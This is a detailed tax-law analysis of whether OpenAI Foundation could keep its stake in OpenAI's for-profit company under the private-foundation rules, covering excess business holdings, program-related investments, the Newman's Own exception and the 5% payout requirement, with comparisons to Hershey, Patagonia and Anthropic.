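Under the IRS's *§ 53.4942(a)–2* (2013), a business counts as part of the charity's own work if it is not an "unrelated trade or business" under section 513, the rule that determines when a charity owes income tax on business profits. It also counts if it belongs to a larger group of activities that serves the charity's purpose, even if it would be unrelated on its own.

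Under section 513, the business's activities must themselves contribute importantly to the charitable purpose. The charity's need for money and its use of the profits do not count. A shoe factory owned by a cancer research charity is therefore unrelated to the charity's purpose, even if all its profits fund the research.

The IRS lists some special cases alongside the general rule, including a business run almost entirely by unpaid workers, a shop that sells donated goods, and a cafeteria that a museum runs for the convenience of its visitors and staff. None of these fits the Company, which pays its employees and sells its own products to the public.

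In the regulation's example of the larger-group rule, a foundation maintains a historic village and owns a company that runs a restaurant and hotel there for visitors. Hotels are ordinarily commercial, but this one helps the public enjoy the historic buildings, so it is functionally related. The hotel company's status as a separate, taxable corporation does not change this.

In the regulation's other example, a foundation publishes a medical journal as part of its research program and sells advertising space in it. The advertising is functionally related even though the foundation may owe income tax on the profits. A business can therefore be unrelated for income tax purposes and still be exempt from the limit on business holdings.

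A related business usually serves the same people as the charity. In Revenue Ruling 74-399, the IRS treated a museum's dining room, cafeteria and snack bar as related. The museum had sized them for its staff and visitors, who reached them through the galleries, and it did not seek customers from the street. Branches of the restaurant across the city would have a much weaker claim to being related.

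### The charity's purpose

The argument for the Company starts from the Foundation's purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If building and deploying such systems serves that purpose, and the Company does both, its business is related to the purpose.

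OpenAI and its critics agree on the wording of the charity's purpose, which appears in its amended articles of 2020. The tax test is narrower and requires a business to be related to the purpose that justifies the charity's exemption. OpenAI told the IRS in 2016 that it did not plan to help develop commercial products, so the IRS could argue that it exempted a research organization and that selling AI models is a different activity.

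The purpose still has to be charitable even if, as OpenAI could argue, it changed only its methods. If a foundation could satisfy section 4943 by adopting "ensuring that cars benefit humanity" as its mission, it could own a car maker without limit. OpenAI would need to point to something charitable in the Company's work beyond making the technology named in the mission.

### Whether building and selling AI serves it

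OpenAI already describes the Company's work as the charity's own. In the 2024 return, OpenAI lists milestones that the charity achieved "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". They include:

- early research on Sora, a model that generates video from text
- a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the safe use of AI in bioscience
- free access to the o1-mini model
- research on training models to reason about written safety rules

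However, the return reports only $7.7 million in expenses for all of this work, and $7.6 million of that was grants. The charity claimed the for-profit's results as accomplishments without reporting the cost of producing them as its own spending. The list is good evidence of how OpenAI sees the connection, but filing such descriptions does not mean the IRS has approved them.

OpenAI defended the connection at greater length in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general on 15 May. The letter answered nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had accused the charity of violating its tax-exempt status. The lawyers argued that OpenAI had to build advanced AI itself to influence how the technology affected society. They also pointed to more than 500 million ChatGPT users, an AI tutor built with the nonprofit Khan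 Academy, and a tool that helps blind people understand images.

On tax, the lawyers argued that a charity can pursue its mission through a for-profit company even if employees and investors also benefit. They gave the example of Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and earns money from partners such as Google. This argument supports OpenAI's right to remain tax-exempt, but it has little bearing on section 4943's limit on business holdings. The limit does not apply to Mozilla Foundation because it is a public charity, and a charity can keep its exemption even if it owns an unrelated business.

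Not for Private Gain, an open letter from April 2025, takes the opposing view that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". The signatories, who include law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, were opposing a plan, since abandoned, to end the nonprofit's control. They did not discuss business holdings, but their main claim about the mission bears directly on relatedness.

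The signatories also rely on OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI also says there that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. The signatories conclude that attracting talent and staying ahead of competitors advances the mission "at best indirectly".

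This does not rule out relatedness. The hotel in the regulation qualifies even though running a hotel is not the same as preserving historic buildings. The signatories accept that building AGI is one way OpenAI chose to pursue its mission. Their objection is stronger against the claim that commercial success serves humanity by keeping OpenAI ahead. A sale that helps the mission only by raising money for the next model fails the section 513 test, which disregards the charity's need for funds.

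The quality of the products matters too. The signatories cite reports that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. If the Company released an unsafe model, it would be hard to describe the release as charitable work. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, thinks people focus too much on whether OpenAI's wealth will go to charity. He considers it equally important whether the product "is serving humanity as they envisioned", which is the relevant question for a functionally related business.

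The recapitalization may have weakened OpenAI's argument. OpenAI used to tell investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The Company's directors now have to weigh shareholders' interests as well. OpenAI agreed with the state attorneys general that the directors would consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but most decisions about prices and customers fall outside that promise. OpenAI says the mission and commercial success "advance together" under the new structure. It would be easier to show that the Company's work is charitable if the Company sometimes gave up revenue for the mission.

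### Subscriptions, advertising and enterprise sales

Free access to ChatGPT is probably OpenAI's best example of charitable work, but the Company also earns money from customers.

A service can be related to a charity's purpose even if the charity charges for it. Museums sell tickets, and hospitals charge patients. OpenAI could argue that someone who pays for ChatGPT to learn chemistry receives the same benefit as someone who uses the free version. The IRS could answer that ordinary companies sell similar subscriptions at similar prices, and that a mission to benefit all of humanity has to reach people who cannot pay. OpenAI could not rely on the fact that subscriptions fund the free version, because spending income on charitable work does not make the business that earned it related. Low prices for students or users in poor countries would help its case more.

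If offering free ChatGPT is charitable, advertisements shown alongside its answers could qualify as part of a larger group of related activities, as the advertisements did in the regulation's medical journal example. The comparison would be weaker if the Company designed ChatGPT mainly to attract advertisers or to keep people using it for longer, because the journal's main purpose was to share medical research.

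Sales to businesses are the hardest to connect to a charitable purpose. If a bank pays for OpenAI's models to process loan applications, the bank gets most of the benefit. Sales to schools or hospitals would be easier to justify. OpenAI could argue more broadly that AI makes the whole economy more productive and that everyone eventually gains. But a power company or a laptop maker could make the same argument, and if it were enough, section 4943 would restrict very few useful businesses.

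The size of the business also matters. For tax years before 13 December 1967, a regulation reproduced by eCFR called for comparing the nature and size of a business with the charitable work it was supposed to serve. It gave the example of a wheat farm that an agricultural college runs as part of its teaching. The current section 513 regulations still call for this comparison. If OpenAI Foundation's charitable work consists of its grants, which came to about $41 million in 2025, a company worth more than $500 billion is far too large to be a supporting part of it. The argument works only if the Company's research and free services are themselves the charitable work and its paid products support that work, as the hotel does in the village example.

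### The whole company or each activity

The Company has several activities, so the result may depend on whether the IRS judges them together or separately. Section 513 treats each income-producing activity separately, even inside a larger organization. The regulation on business enterprises refers to that section, which suggests that sales to business customers could count as an unrelated business even if free ChatGPT did not.

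By contrast, the larger-group rule allows an unrelated activity to qualify because of the related work around it. But the activity must be connected to that work as well as share its owner. A steel mill would not qualify just because the foundation that owned it also owned a historic village.

The rules are also unclear about how to treat shares in a company that has both related and unrelated businesses. The IRS's general statement of the limit refers to a corporation "conducting a business which is not substantially related" to the foundation's purposes. On a strict reading, one substantial unrelated business would bring all the corporation's stock under the limit. A more generous reading would exclude all the stock if the company's main work was related and the rest supported that work.

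Neither reading divides the shares in proportion to the related work. The Treasury did write a proportional rule for buildings that a foundation uses for both charitable and other purposes. Its regulations generally divide such a building between the two uses, and treat it as entirely charitable once charitable use reaches 95%. They contain no similar calculation for functionally related businesses, so OpenAI could not safely assume that if 70% of the Company's work were related, only 30% of its stock would count toward the holdings limit.

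The Company could try to solve this by moving enterprise sales into a separate corporation and distributing its shares to the existing shareholders. Suppose that corporation took half of the Company's value, all ordinary shares carried votes, and the IRS accepted that the remaining business was related. The Foundation would own 26% of each corporation, but only its 26% of the sales corporation would count toward the limit. Its excess would fall from $32.4 billion to about $16.2 billion. But both corporations would depend on the same models, so separating them might be expensive and leave the sales corporation with little business of its own.

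As the Company now operates, the Foundation probably could not rely on the exclusion for its whole stake without a favourable ruling. It has a serious argument that research and free access qualify, and a plausible one that advertising and some subscriptions do. General enterprise sales are the main obstacle, because the Company sells to businesses whether or not their work is connected to a charitable purpose.

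### If a related company becomes more commercial

If a company qualifies at first but later loses its exclusion, *Business enterprise; definition* treats the foundation as having acquired its interest "other than by purchase". The foundation then normally has five years, rather than 90 days, to sell any excess holdings.

Suppose the Foundation became a private foundation for all purposes on 1 January 2030, when the Company still qualified as functionally related. If the Company became too commercial on 1 July 2032, the Foundation would generally have until mid-2037 to reduce its holding. If the IRS concluded that the Company had never qualified, the Foundation would not get that time and would face the uncertain deadline for a charity that already owns too much stock when its tax class changes.

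### Program-related investments

A program-related investment is one a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose. Producing income or increasing the value of property cannot be a significant purpose, and the investment cannot be a way to fund lobbying or election campaigns. It must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation must make it for that reason.

The first example in *Exception for Program-Related Investments* is a small business in a run-down city neighborhood, owned by members of a disadvantaged minority group who cannot get ordinary financing on terms they can afford. A foundation can lend them money at a low rate to encourage economic development in the neighborhood. The same loan to a successful chain of shops would look like an ordinary investment.

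A program-related investment can make money. Under the regulations, high returns are evidence that the foundation wanted income, but they are not conclusive by themselves. Another factor is whether investors interested only in profit would be likely to invest on the same terms.

In 2016, the IRS added examples of how this works for company shares. In one, a foundation buys stock in a drug company's subsidiary to get the subsidiary to develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries. Without such an investment, drug companies would not develop the vaccine because the expected return is too low. The subsidiary has to make the vaccine affordable to those people and publish its research, but it may sell the vaccine to others at market prices.

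Another example is closer to OpenAI's situation. A new recycling company in a developing country has sold shares to a few commercial investors who care about the environment, but it cannot raise enough money because its expected return is too low for the risk. A foundation buys the same common stock on the same terms. The investment qualifies, even though the shares could become very valuable if the company succeeds. A foundation's investment can therefore qualify even if profit-seeking investors buy the same shares.

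The recycling company needed a foundation because other investors would not provide enough money. OpenAI would have difficulty making the same argument because investors are eager to finance the Company, and agreed in March 2026 to put in $122 billion. The Foundation could answer that it did not buy its stake to earn a return. It created the for-profit in 2019 because donations could not pay for the research, and it took an interest in the new partnership in exchange for its assets. This is a fairly good argument about its purpose in 2019.

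It is harder to argue that the ordinary shares the Foundation received in 2025 are a program-related investment. Such an investment can change form and keep its status if the foundation is protecting the investment or pursuing its charitable purpose. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation gives outsiders an option to buy its stock, and the investment still qualifies. But producing income can't be a significant purpose of the investment, and that sounds very much like the purpose OpenAI described in its May 2025 letter. The letter presented the recapitalization as a way to give the nonprofit better access to capital and fund its charitable activities in line with the Company's "revenues and profits". The Foundation also has a right to more shares that pays off only if the Company's share price rises more than tenfold.

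### Class N stock as a program-related investment

The Foundation might have more success by claiming the exclusion only for its Class N stock. It holds that stock to choose the Company's directors and protect the mission, and that purpose is charitable if the mission is. Its case would be strongest if the stock paid no meaningful dividends and the Foundation did not intend to sell it. An investor interested only in profit might still want control of the Company, but would probably use it differently.

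Excluding the Class N stock could matter more than excluding the ordinary shares. If Class N carries all the votes for directors, the Foundation's excess holdings are all in that stock. Excluding it could eliminate the excess without requiring the Foundation to sell any shares or give up control of the board.

The IRS might object that the Foundation received both kinds of stock in one transaction and uses its control to protect the value of its ordinary shares. The argument also depends on Class N being a separate investment and on the regulations' method of counting votes. Relying on it without a ruling would be unwise, but it deserves more attention than the argument that a $140.2 billion stake has no significant income purpose.

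### How the Foundation reports the stake

On its 2024 return, OpenAI's charity did not report program-related investments of at least 5% of its total assets, or about $733,000, the threshold for a separate schedule. It also answered "No" to the equivalent questions about other securities and other assets. The for-profit interest therefore did not appear on the balance sheet at anything close to its market value, and the answers do not show that OpenAI had considered and rejected the program-related label.

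The same return reports less than $1,000 of gross income from unrelated businesses. This could mean that OpenAI regarded the for-profit's business as related. It could also mean that the charity held its interest through a taxable corporation, or that the partnership allocated it no income that year.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the amounts for 2025, but these figures do not show how the Foundation classified the holdings. The 5% threshold would have been about $8.4 billion, so the Foundation should have answered "Yes" to at least one of the three questions. Listing the shares as program-related would suggest that the Foundation sees them as part of its charitable work. If it listed them as other securities, the IRS could cite the return against the Foundation in a later dispute. Neither answer would bind the IRS,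 which would look at why the Foundation acquired the shares and what the Company does.

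## The Newman's Own exception and other ways charities keep companies

Since 2018, a private foundation has been able to own an entire company if it meets the strict conditions of section 4943(g), which Congress wrote for the foundation that inherited Paul Newman's salad dressing business. OpenAI Foundation would fail at least one of these conditions today, but its Class N stock gives it a better argument that it meets the ownership condition than its 26% stake alone would.

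### How Newman's Own kept its company

The actor Paul Newman and his friend A. E. Hotchner started a food company in 1982 and gave away the profits. When Newman died in 2008, he left the company, the brand and his publicity rights to Newman's Own Foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Newman’s Own Foundation Pushes Through Exception* (2018) identifies the business as No Limit LLC, which the foundation owned outright.

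Because Newman's Own Foundation received the company as a bequest, it had five years to reduce its holding, and in 2013 the IRS gave it five more. It had to give up at least 80% of the company by 2018. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reported a deadline of November 2018, after which a 200% tax on the excess holding would apply. If the company had been worth $100 million, the excess would have been $80 million and the tax $160 million.

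A sale at a fair price would not have cost charity any money at the time. But a buyer would have had no obligation to keep giving away the profits, and the promise to do so was much of the brand's appeal.

Two tax lawyers, Fox and Headley, write in *Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule Allows Private Foundations* that Robert Forrester, who ran the foundation, spent years building support for a change in the law. The House and Senate both included the change in drafts of the 2017 tax bill. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, then struck it out, according to Newser's *Quirk in Senate Rules Could Kill Newman's Own*. The Senate was passing the bill under a special procedure for budget measures, and the parliamentarian decides what that procedure allows.

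Congress revived the provision two months later in the Bipartisan Budget Act, which President Trump signed on 9 February 2018, about nine months before the Newman's Own deadline. The provision applies to tax years that begin after 31 December 2017.

In a passage that Fox and Headley quote, the House Ways and Means Committee said it wanted to encourage companies that give their after-tax profits to charity. It also wanted to ensure that "the donor's heirs cannot improperly benefit from the arrangement". The conditions on family members and loans follow from that second aim.

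Any private foundation can use the exception if it qualifies, but few are likely to. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Business Holdings and 4943(g)* (2018) suggests that it would suit a philanthropist with no children who leaves everything to charity. Newman's Own has since invited other companies to adopt its model. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Newman’s Own Invites More Companies to Donate 100 Percent of Their Profits* reports that Humanitix, an Australian company that sells event tickets, was the second founding member of the Newman's Own club.

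### All of the voting stock

The foundation must hold 100% of the company's voting stock at all times during the tax year, with no allowance for small shortfalls. Suppose a foundation owns all of a $10 billion company, and the company gives an engineer voting shares equal to 0.1% of the total. The foundation loses the exception for that year. Because it holds 99.9% of the votes and the basic limit is 20%, its excess is about $8 billion and the first tax is about $800 million, unless a grace period applies.

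Only corporations issue voting stock, so Fox and Headley think the exception applies only to corporations. An LLC like No Limit can choose to be taxed as a corporation. OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation, but the capped-profit partnership that preceded it would have had trouble meeting this condition.

Outsiders can apparently own nonvoting stock, because the law Congress passed mentions only voting stock. Earlier bills required the foundation to hold "all ownership interests", and the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of Certain Tax Legislation Enacted in the 115th Congress* (2019) still describes the condition that way. But a court would normally follow the enacted words, especially since Congress did not adopt the stricter version.

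If OpenAI's ordinary shares carry the votes, the Foundation holds far less than 100% of the voting stock. Outside investors own most of the Company and continue to finance it. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalization. The Foundation could not qualify by buying these investors out, because the exception does not cover purchased shares.

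### Whether Class N stock could be enough

The result may be different if only Class N stock counts as voting stock, because the Foundation would then hold 100% of the voting stock. That would exceed the basic limit by as much as possible, but the exception in section 4943(g) requires it.

The argument is fragile because the Foundation needs 100% of the voting power, and other shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. If the IRS treated that right as even 1% of the voting power, the Foundation would hold 99% and would not qualify for the exception. Under the basic limit, the same 1% would barely change the calculation.

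The Company's Class B stock creates a similar risk if its holders can vote on directors. The Foundation would also have to persuade the IRS that the Joint Committee's description of the law is wrong, although the U.S. Code supports the Foundation on that point.

The Company could resolve the doubts about voting by amending its certificate so that no other stock can elect or remove directors. Investors would probably want something in return, since removing directors is their only direct power over the board.

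### Acquired other than by purchase

The foundation must have acquired all of its interests in the company, including nonvoting stock, by means other than purchase, such as a gift or bequest. The earlier bills accepted only interests that passed to the foundation on someone's death, but the enacted version also allows gifts from living donors.

The IRS could argue that the Foundation purchased its ordinary shares and Class N stock in the recapitalization by giving up its claim to profits above the caps. The Foundation could answer that it had created the business and only replaced one kind of interest in it with another. This answer is stronger for the Class N stock than for the ordinary shares, because the Foundation already controlled the business before the recapitalization and put in no new money.

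Future purchases would be harder to reconcile with the exception. If exercising the warrant counts as buying shares, the Foundation would have to choose between the additional shares and the exception. It would face the same choice in an ordinary funding round, because if it bought even one new share to limit its dilution, not all of its interests would meet the condition.

### All profits to the foundation

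Within 120 days after its tax year ends, the company must distribute an amount equal to its net operating income to the foundation. For a company on the calendar year, the deadline is 30 April, or 29 April in a leap year.

Net operating income is the company's gross income minus the deductions directly connected with earning it, its income tax, and a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs. The table shows this calculation for an invented maker of medical imaging software and for OpenAI's Company in an imagined profitable year, with tax at the 21% federal rate.

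| | Imaging company | OpenAI's Company |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $400 million | $150 billion |
| Deductions | $300 million | $100 billion |
| Income tax | $21 million | $10.5 billion |
| Reserve | $39 million | $20 billion |
| Due to the foundation | $40 million | $19.5 billion |

OpenAI Foundation could not receive its $19.5 billion through an ordinary dividend. OpenAI says all equity holders now own the same type of stock and participate proportionally. If the Foundation owns 26% of that stock, the Company would have to pay all shareholders $75 billion, almost twice its after-tax profit of $39.5 billion, for $19.5 billion to reach the Foundation.

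The Company could instead pay the whole amount on the Class N stock, but its other shareholders would then receive none of that year's distributed profits. Fox and Headley see the same problem for any company with outside investors and conclude that the exception allows only outside shares with no right to dividends. Investors in technology companies often go years without a dividend, but they do not usually agree to give up the right to one.

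This condition may currently be the easiest for OpenAI to meet, because a company with no net operating income has nothing to distribute. The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, 2026). Cash burn differs from a tax loss because if the Company spends $10 billion on equipment, for example, it may have to deduct the cost over several years. Still, a company that burns this much cash probably has no profit to distribute.

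The reserve could postpone the obligation even after the Company becomes profitable. If the Company needed all $39.5 billion in the example for new data centers, it could claim the full amount as a reserve and distribute nothing. The statute does not define a reasonable reserve, and Fox and Headley expected the Treasury to explain the term in regulations. The IRS might accept a large reserve in a year of heavy construction, but a company that reserved all its profits every year would defeat the purpose of the rule.

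### Donors and their families

The company must be independent of the foundation's major donors. Neither a substantial contributor nor a member of the contributor's family can be a director, officer, trustee, manager, employee or contractor of the company. Unlike the self-dealing rules, this requirement counts brothers and sisters as family.

This condition is severe for founders. A founder who gives her company to a foundation becomes a substantial contributor and has to leave it. Her son cannot work there either, even as a junior programmer at a normal salary. Fox and Headley think the condition makes the exception unworkable for most family businesses.

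The OpenAI Foundation could not use the exception while anyone who had given the charity enough to become a substantial contributor still worked for the Company. That could include Sam Altman or another founder, but outsiders cannot tell from the public copy of the 2024 return, which omits donors' names.

The ban on contractors could also apply to suppliers. If Microsoft had ever been a substantial contributor to the charity itself, the Company would lose the exception by buying cloud computing from Microsoft, however good the terms.

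The company also cannot have an outstanding loan to a substantial contributor or a contributor's relative. If the company lent a donor's daughter $50,000 to buy a house, the foundation would lose the exception for every year in which she still owed any of the money. The condition does not cover loans from a donor to the company.

### Shared directors

Directors and officers of the company and relatives of a substantial contributor must together make up less than half of the foundation's board. The foundation can still choose the company's board, and a minority of the foundation's directors can sit on it.

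The OpenAI Foundation fails this condition. Six of its ten directors would have to be outsiders, but nine reportedly also sat on the Company's board in September 2026. California requires a second separate director, which would bring the number of outsiders to two.

Five of the nine could resign from the Company's board while staying on the Foundation's. If the Foundation preferred to keep all nine in both roles, it would need nine more directors who served only on its own board, for a total of nineteen. The resignations would be much simpler and would address the criticism that the two boards are too close. The Foundation would not lose any power, because it would appoint the five replacements.

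The condition does not guarantee much independence from a donor. It excludes a donor's relatives from the required majority but does not mention the donor, so a founder who donates could apparently count toward it. Fox and Headley point out that, depending on state law, her family might also keep the right to appoint the foundation's directors. She could then fill most of the seats with friends who met the condition.

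### Organizations that cannot use the exception

The exception in Section 4943(g) applies only to actual private foundations. It excludes donor-advised funds and the supporting organizations that are subject to the business holdings limit. A founder who wants to give her whole company to charity therefore cannot use the exception through a donor-advised fund, even if the fund would receive all the profit.

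The exception also excludes charitable trusts that the tax code treats like private foundations although they have not obtained their own exemption, and split-interest trusts, which benefit both private people and charity. A split-interest trust might, for example, pay income to a widow for life and then give what remains to a museum.

None of these exclusions would apply to OpenAI Foundation if it became a private foundation. If it instead became a Type III supporting organization of the less closely integrated kind, it would face the 20% limit and be excluded from the exception.

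### A temporary exemption for OpenAI

OpenAI could conceivably meet all the conditions for a few years without giving the Foundation more of the Company. Suppose the Foundation became a private foundation for all purposes on 1 January 2030, while the Company was still losing money. Suppose also that the Class N stock was all of the voting stock, that the recapitalization was not a purchase, that five directors had left the Company's board, and that no major donor or relative of one had a role at the Company or a loan from it. The Foundation could then keep its whole stake, including the ordinary shares, without owing the tax on excess business holdings.

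Once the Company had net operating income, it would have to pay all of it to the Foundation, or the Foundation would lose the exception for that year and could owe tax on its excess Class N stock. The self-dealing ban would apply whether or not the Foundation kept the exception, because section 4943(g) suspends only the tax on business holdings.

The IRS would have good reason to resist this argument. Section 4943(g) describes an "independently-operated philanthropic business", and the House committee had in mind a company that gives its profits to charity. OpenAI's outside investors own most of the Company and expect to share in its profits. A court that read the text closely might still accept the argument, because Congress chose to test voting stock and annual income rather than who owns most of the company's value. But the Foundation would have to win on every one of several disputed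 questions.

### What a qualifying AI company would look like

The imaging company in the table fits the exception much better. Suppose its founder had no children and left all her shares to a foundation when she died. Professional managers run the company, none of her relatives works there, and most of the foundation's directors have no role in it. The company sends the foundation $40 million by 30 April and keeps $39 million for the next version of its software.

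A company that a foundation wholly owns could still reward its staff if the business did well. Seyfarth's *Be the Next Paul Newman* (2018) discusses equity-based incentives in such a company. Employees could receive cash bonuses that rise with the company's value but carry no votes. The bonuses would generally be deductible pay, so they would reduce the amount due to the foundation.

Raising large sums would be much harder. The company could not sell voting shares, and investors would probably pay little for nonvoting shares that could never receive a dividend. It would have to rely mostly on its own earnings and on loans. At 6% interest, a company that borrowed $122 billion, the amount OpenAI raised from investors in March 2026, would owe about $7.3 billion in interest every year, whether or not its models made money.

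A company that sells specialized AI tools or builds its products on other companies' models could therefore qualify. A company that trains the most advanced models would find it very difficult to qualify unless it was already profitable enough to pay for its own computing.

### How other organizations keep companies

Howard Hughes Medical Institute owned all of Hughes Aircraft, a large defense contractor, and claimed to be a medical research organization. The Joint Committee on Taxation lists these organizations as public charities regardless of their sources of support, so the limit on business holdings does not apply to them. The IRS disputed the claim for years. The institute sold the company to General Motors in 1985 for about $5 billion. In 1987 it settled with the IRS by paying $35 million and agreeing to spend an extra $500 million on research over ten years. OpenAI Foundation could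 not copy this structure by making grants, because a medical research organization has to conduct research itself in conjunction with a hospital. Under the regulations, it is also generally expected to spend 3.5% of its endowment each year or use more than half of its assets for research. On $167 billion, 3.5% would be about $5.8 billion a year. The Foundation would also have to replace AGI with medical research as its main work.

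Milton Hershey and his wife founded a boarding school in 1909, and its trust holds around a quarter of the shares in the Hershey chocolate company, a stake similar in size to OpenAI Foundation's in OpenAI. But the trust has about 80% of the votes because most of its shares carry ten votes each. A school with regular teachers and students counts as a public charity, so the trust can keep control without meeting section 4943(g). The state can still restrict what the trust does with its shares. When the trust tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it, and the trustees abandoned the sale. OpenAI Foundation would have to run a school itself to use the same exemption. Grants to schools or free ChatGPT accounts for students would not be enough.

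The owners of Patagonia, the clothing company, avoided the limit by giving their shares to recipients that were not 501(c)(3) charities. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the nonvoting stock, 98% of the company, to the Holdfast Collective, a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4). They put the voting stock, the other 2%, into a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal instead of to benefit particular people. Private foundations are a subset of 501(c)(3) organizations, so neither recipient could be one. The family received no charitable deduction for the shares. A social welfare organization can also lobby and take some part in politics, which makes it attractive to an environmental campaigner. OpenAI Foundation could not easily do the same, because its assets are already committed to charity and it could not simply give them to an organization with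 broader purposes.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some observers compare OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the maker of Ozempic. The Danish foundation avoids the American limit largely because section 4943 generally does not apply to a foreign foundation that gets almost all of its support, apart from investment income, from outside the United States. OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so it cannot use that rule.

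Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that holds a special class of stock. This stock lets the trust elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust is a purpose trust rather than a 501(c)(3) charity that owns the company, so section 4943 does not limit its votes. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, attribute the unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic to concerns about AI safety. They propose that the law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, which would not require a charity to own any part of the company.

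A trust like Anthropic's does not provide billions of dollars for grants. OpenAI could try to keep both advantages by moving the Class N stock to an independent purpose trust and leaving the ordinary shares with the Foundation. If the ordinary shares carried no votes for directors and the trust was not a disqualified person, the Foundation could keep all of those shares. But it would no longer control the Company, and it would have to justify giving away a right that might be very valuable.

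## The payout rule, the investment tax and whether the regime should apply

A private foundation that lawfully keeps its company must still spend about 5% of its investment assets on charity every year and pay a 1.39% tax on its investment income. Neither requirement applies to public charities. A 5% payout on the assets that OpenAI Foundation reported for the end of 2025 would be about $8.35 billion a year, compared with the roughly $41 million it granted in 2025.

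### How the payout rule works

Section 4942 bases a foundation's required payout on 5% of the market value of its assets, excluding those it uses directly for charitable work and subtracting any debt it took on to buy the rest. A foundation with a $20 million museum building and $100 million of shares has to pay out about $5 million, because the building does not count. The regulations also exclude 1.5% of the investment assets as cash the foundation needs for its work, and the foundation can subtract its investment tax from the payout.

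A foundation must make each year's payout by the end of the following year. Grants to public charities, reasonable running costs, purchases of property for charitable use, and program-related investments all count toward it. A grant to an organization that the foundation or its insiders control generally does not count unless that organization soon spends the money or passes it on.

A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall for each year it remains unpaid. If it still does not distribute the money after the IRS sends a notice, it can owe another 100%. If OpenAI Foundation owed $8.35 billion for 2030 and had distributed only $1 billion by the end of 2031, the 30% tax would be about $2.2 billion and the 100% tax would be $7.35 billion. The Foundation would still have to give the missing $7.35 billion to charity.

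The extra year makes it hard to tell from a single return whether a foundation has complied. *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian summary of a Fortune report, puts the Musk Foundation's assets at about $16 billion and its 2025 giving at almost $400 million. A 5 percent payout on $16 billion would be $800 million, but the foundation can make up a shortfall the following year.

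### Five percent of OpenAI Foundation's assets

The $8.35 billion figure counts the $26.8 billion of rights to future shares as assets, because they have a value and no exclusion in section 4942 clearly fits them. Without them, the payout would be 5% of the $140.2 billion of existing shares, or about $7 billion. At the September 2026 estimate of close to $200 billion, the payout would be about $10 billion, slightly more than the Gates Foundation plans to spend in a year.

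The Foundation could not reduce these figures much by arguing that its stake is too big to sell at the market price. Congress capped the discount for large or hard-to-sell blocks of securities at 10%, and the full discount would lower the payout on the existing shares to about $6.3 billion.

Comparing $8.35 billion with the $41 million granted in 2025 is a little unfair, because the Foundation held its new shares for only 65 days of that year and the regulations count an asset in proportion to the days a foundation owns it. If the Foundation had been a private foundation in 2025, the payout on the $167 billion would have been about $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. This estimate excludes the value of its earlier interest in the partnership.

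The Foundation would probably have missed even that lower figure. 凤凰网 reported that by early December 2026 it had paid only several hundred million dollars of its $1 billion pledge. The announced parts of the pledge include $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy (La Nación, *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, announced on 1 October (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). A pledge or an approved grant does not usually count toward the payout until the foundation pays it.

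| Period | What the Foundation gave or promised | Share of an $8.35 billion payout |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million paid | 0.1% |
| 2025 | About $41 million granted | 0.5% |
| Year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion pledged | 12% |

A charity that becomes a private foundation can increase its giving gradually. In its first four full years it has to distribute only 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of the normal amount, if it sets the rest aside for specific charitable projects and pays for them within five years. If the normal amount stayed at $8.35 billion a year, the Foundation would have to distribute $16.7 billion over those four years instead of $33.4 billion.

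Most of the payout would have to come from the Company's shares, since the Foundation owns little else. If the Foundation gave away 5% of its ordinary shares each year and the Company issued no new ones, its stake would fall from 26% to about 20.1% after five years. On the simple calculation, the payout rule would then have brought the stake almost down to the section 4943 limit. The stake could still rise in value if the share price grew faster than 5% a year.

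### If the shares count as charitable assets

The required payout could be very small if the IRS accepted that the Company carries out the Foundation's charitable work. Section 4942 excludes an interest in a functionally related business, or a program-related investment, from the calculation, as it does the museum's building. If this exclusion covered all the shares and rights, and the Foundation's only other asset was $1 billion in bonds, the Foundation would have to pay out about $50 million a year, the size of its 2026 fund for local nonprofits.

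If OpenAI won this argument, the Foundation's critics would therefore gain little from private foundation status, since mainly the self-dealing ban and the investment tax would still apply. So the argument that selling AI is not charitable work matters as much to the Foundation's grants as to its control of the Company.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Bret Taylor testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a grantmaking one, and that the Company did the research and ensured safety. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that the Company carries out the mission. The IRS could answer that a grantmaker's own charitable work is making grants, and that shares it holds to pay for them are an investment.

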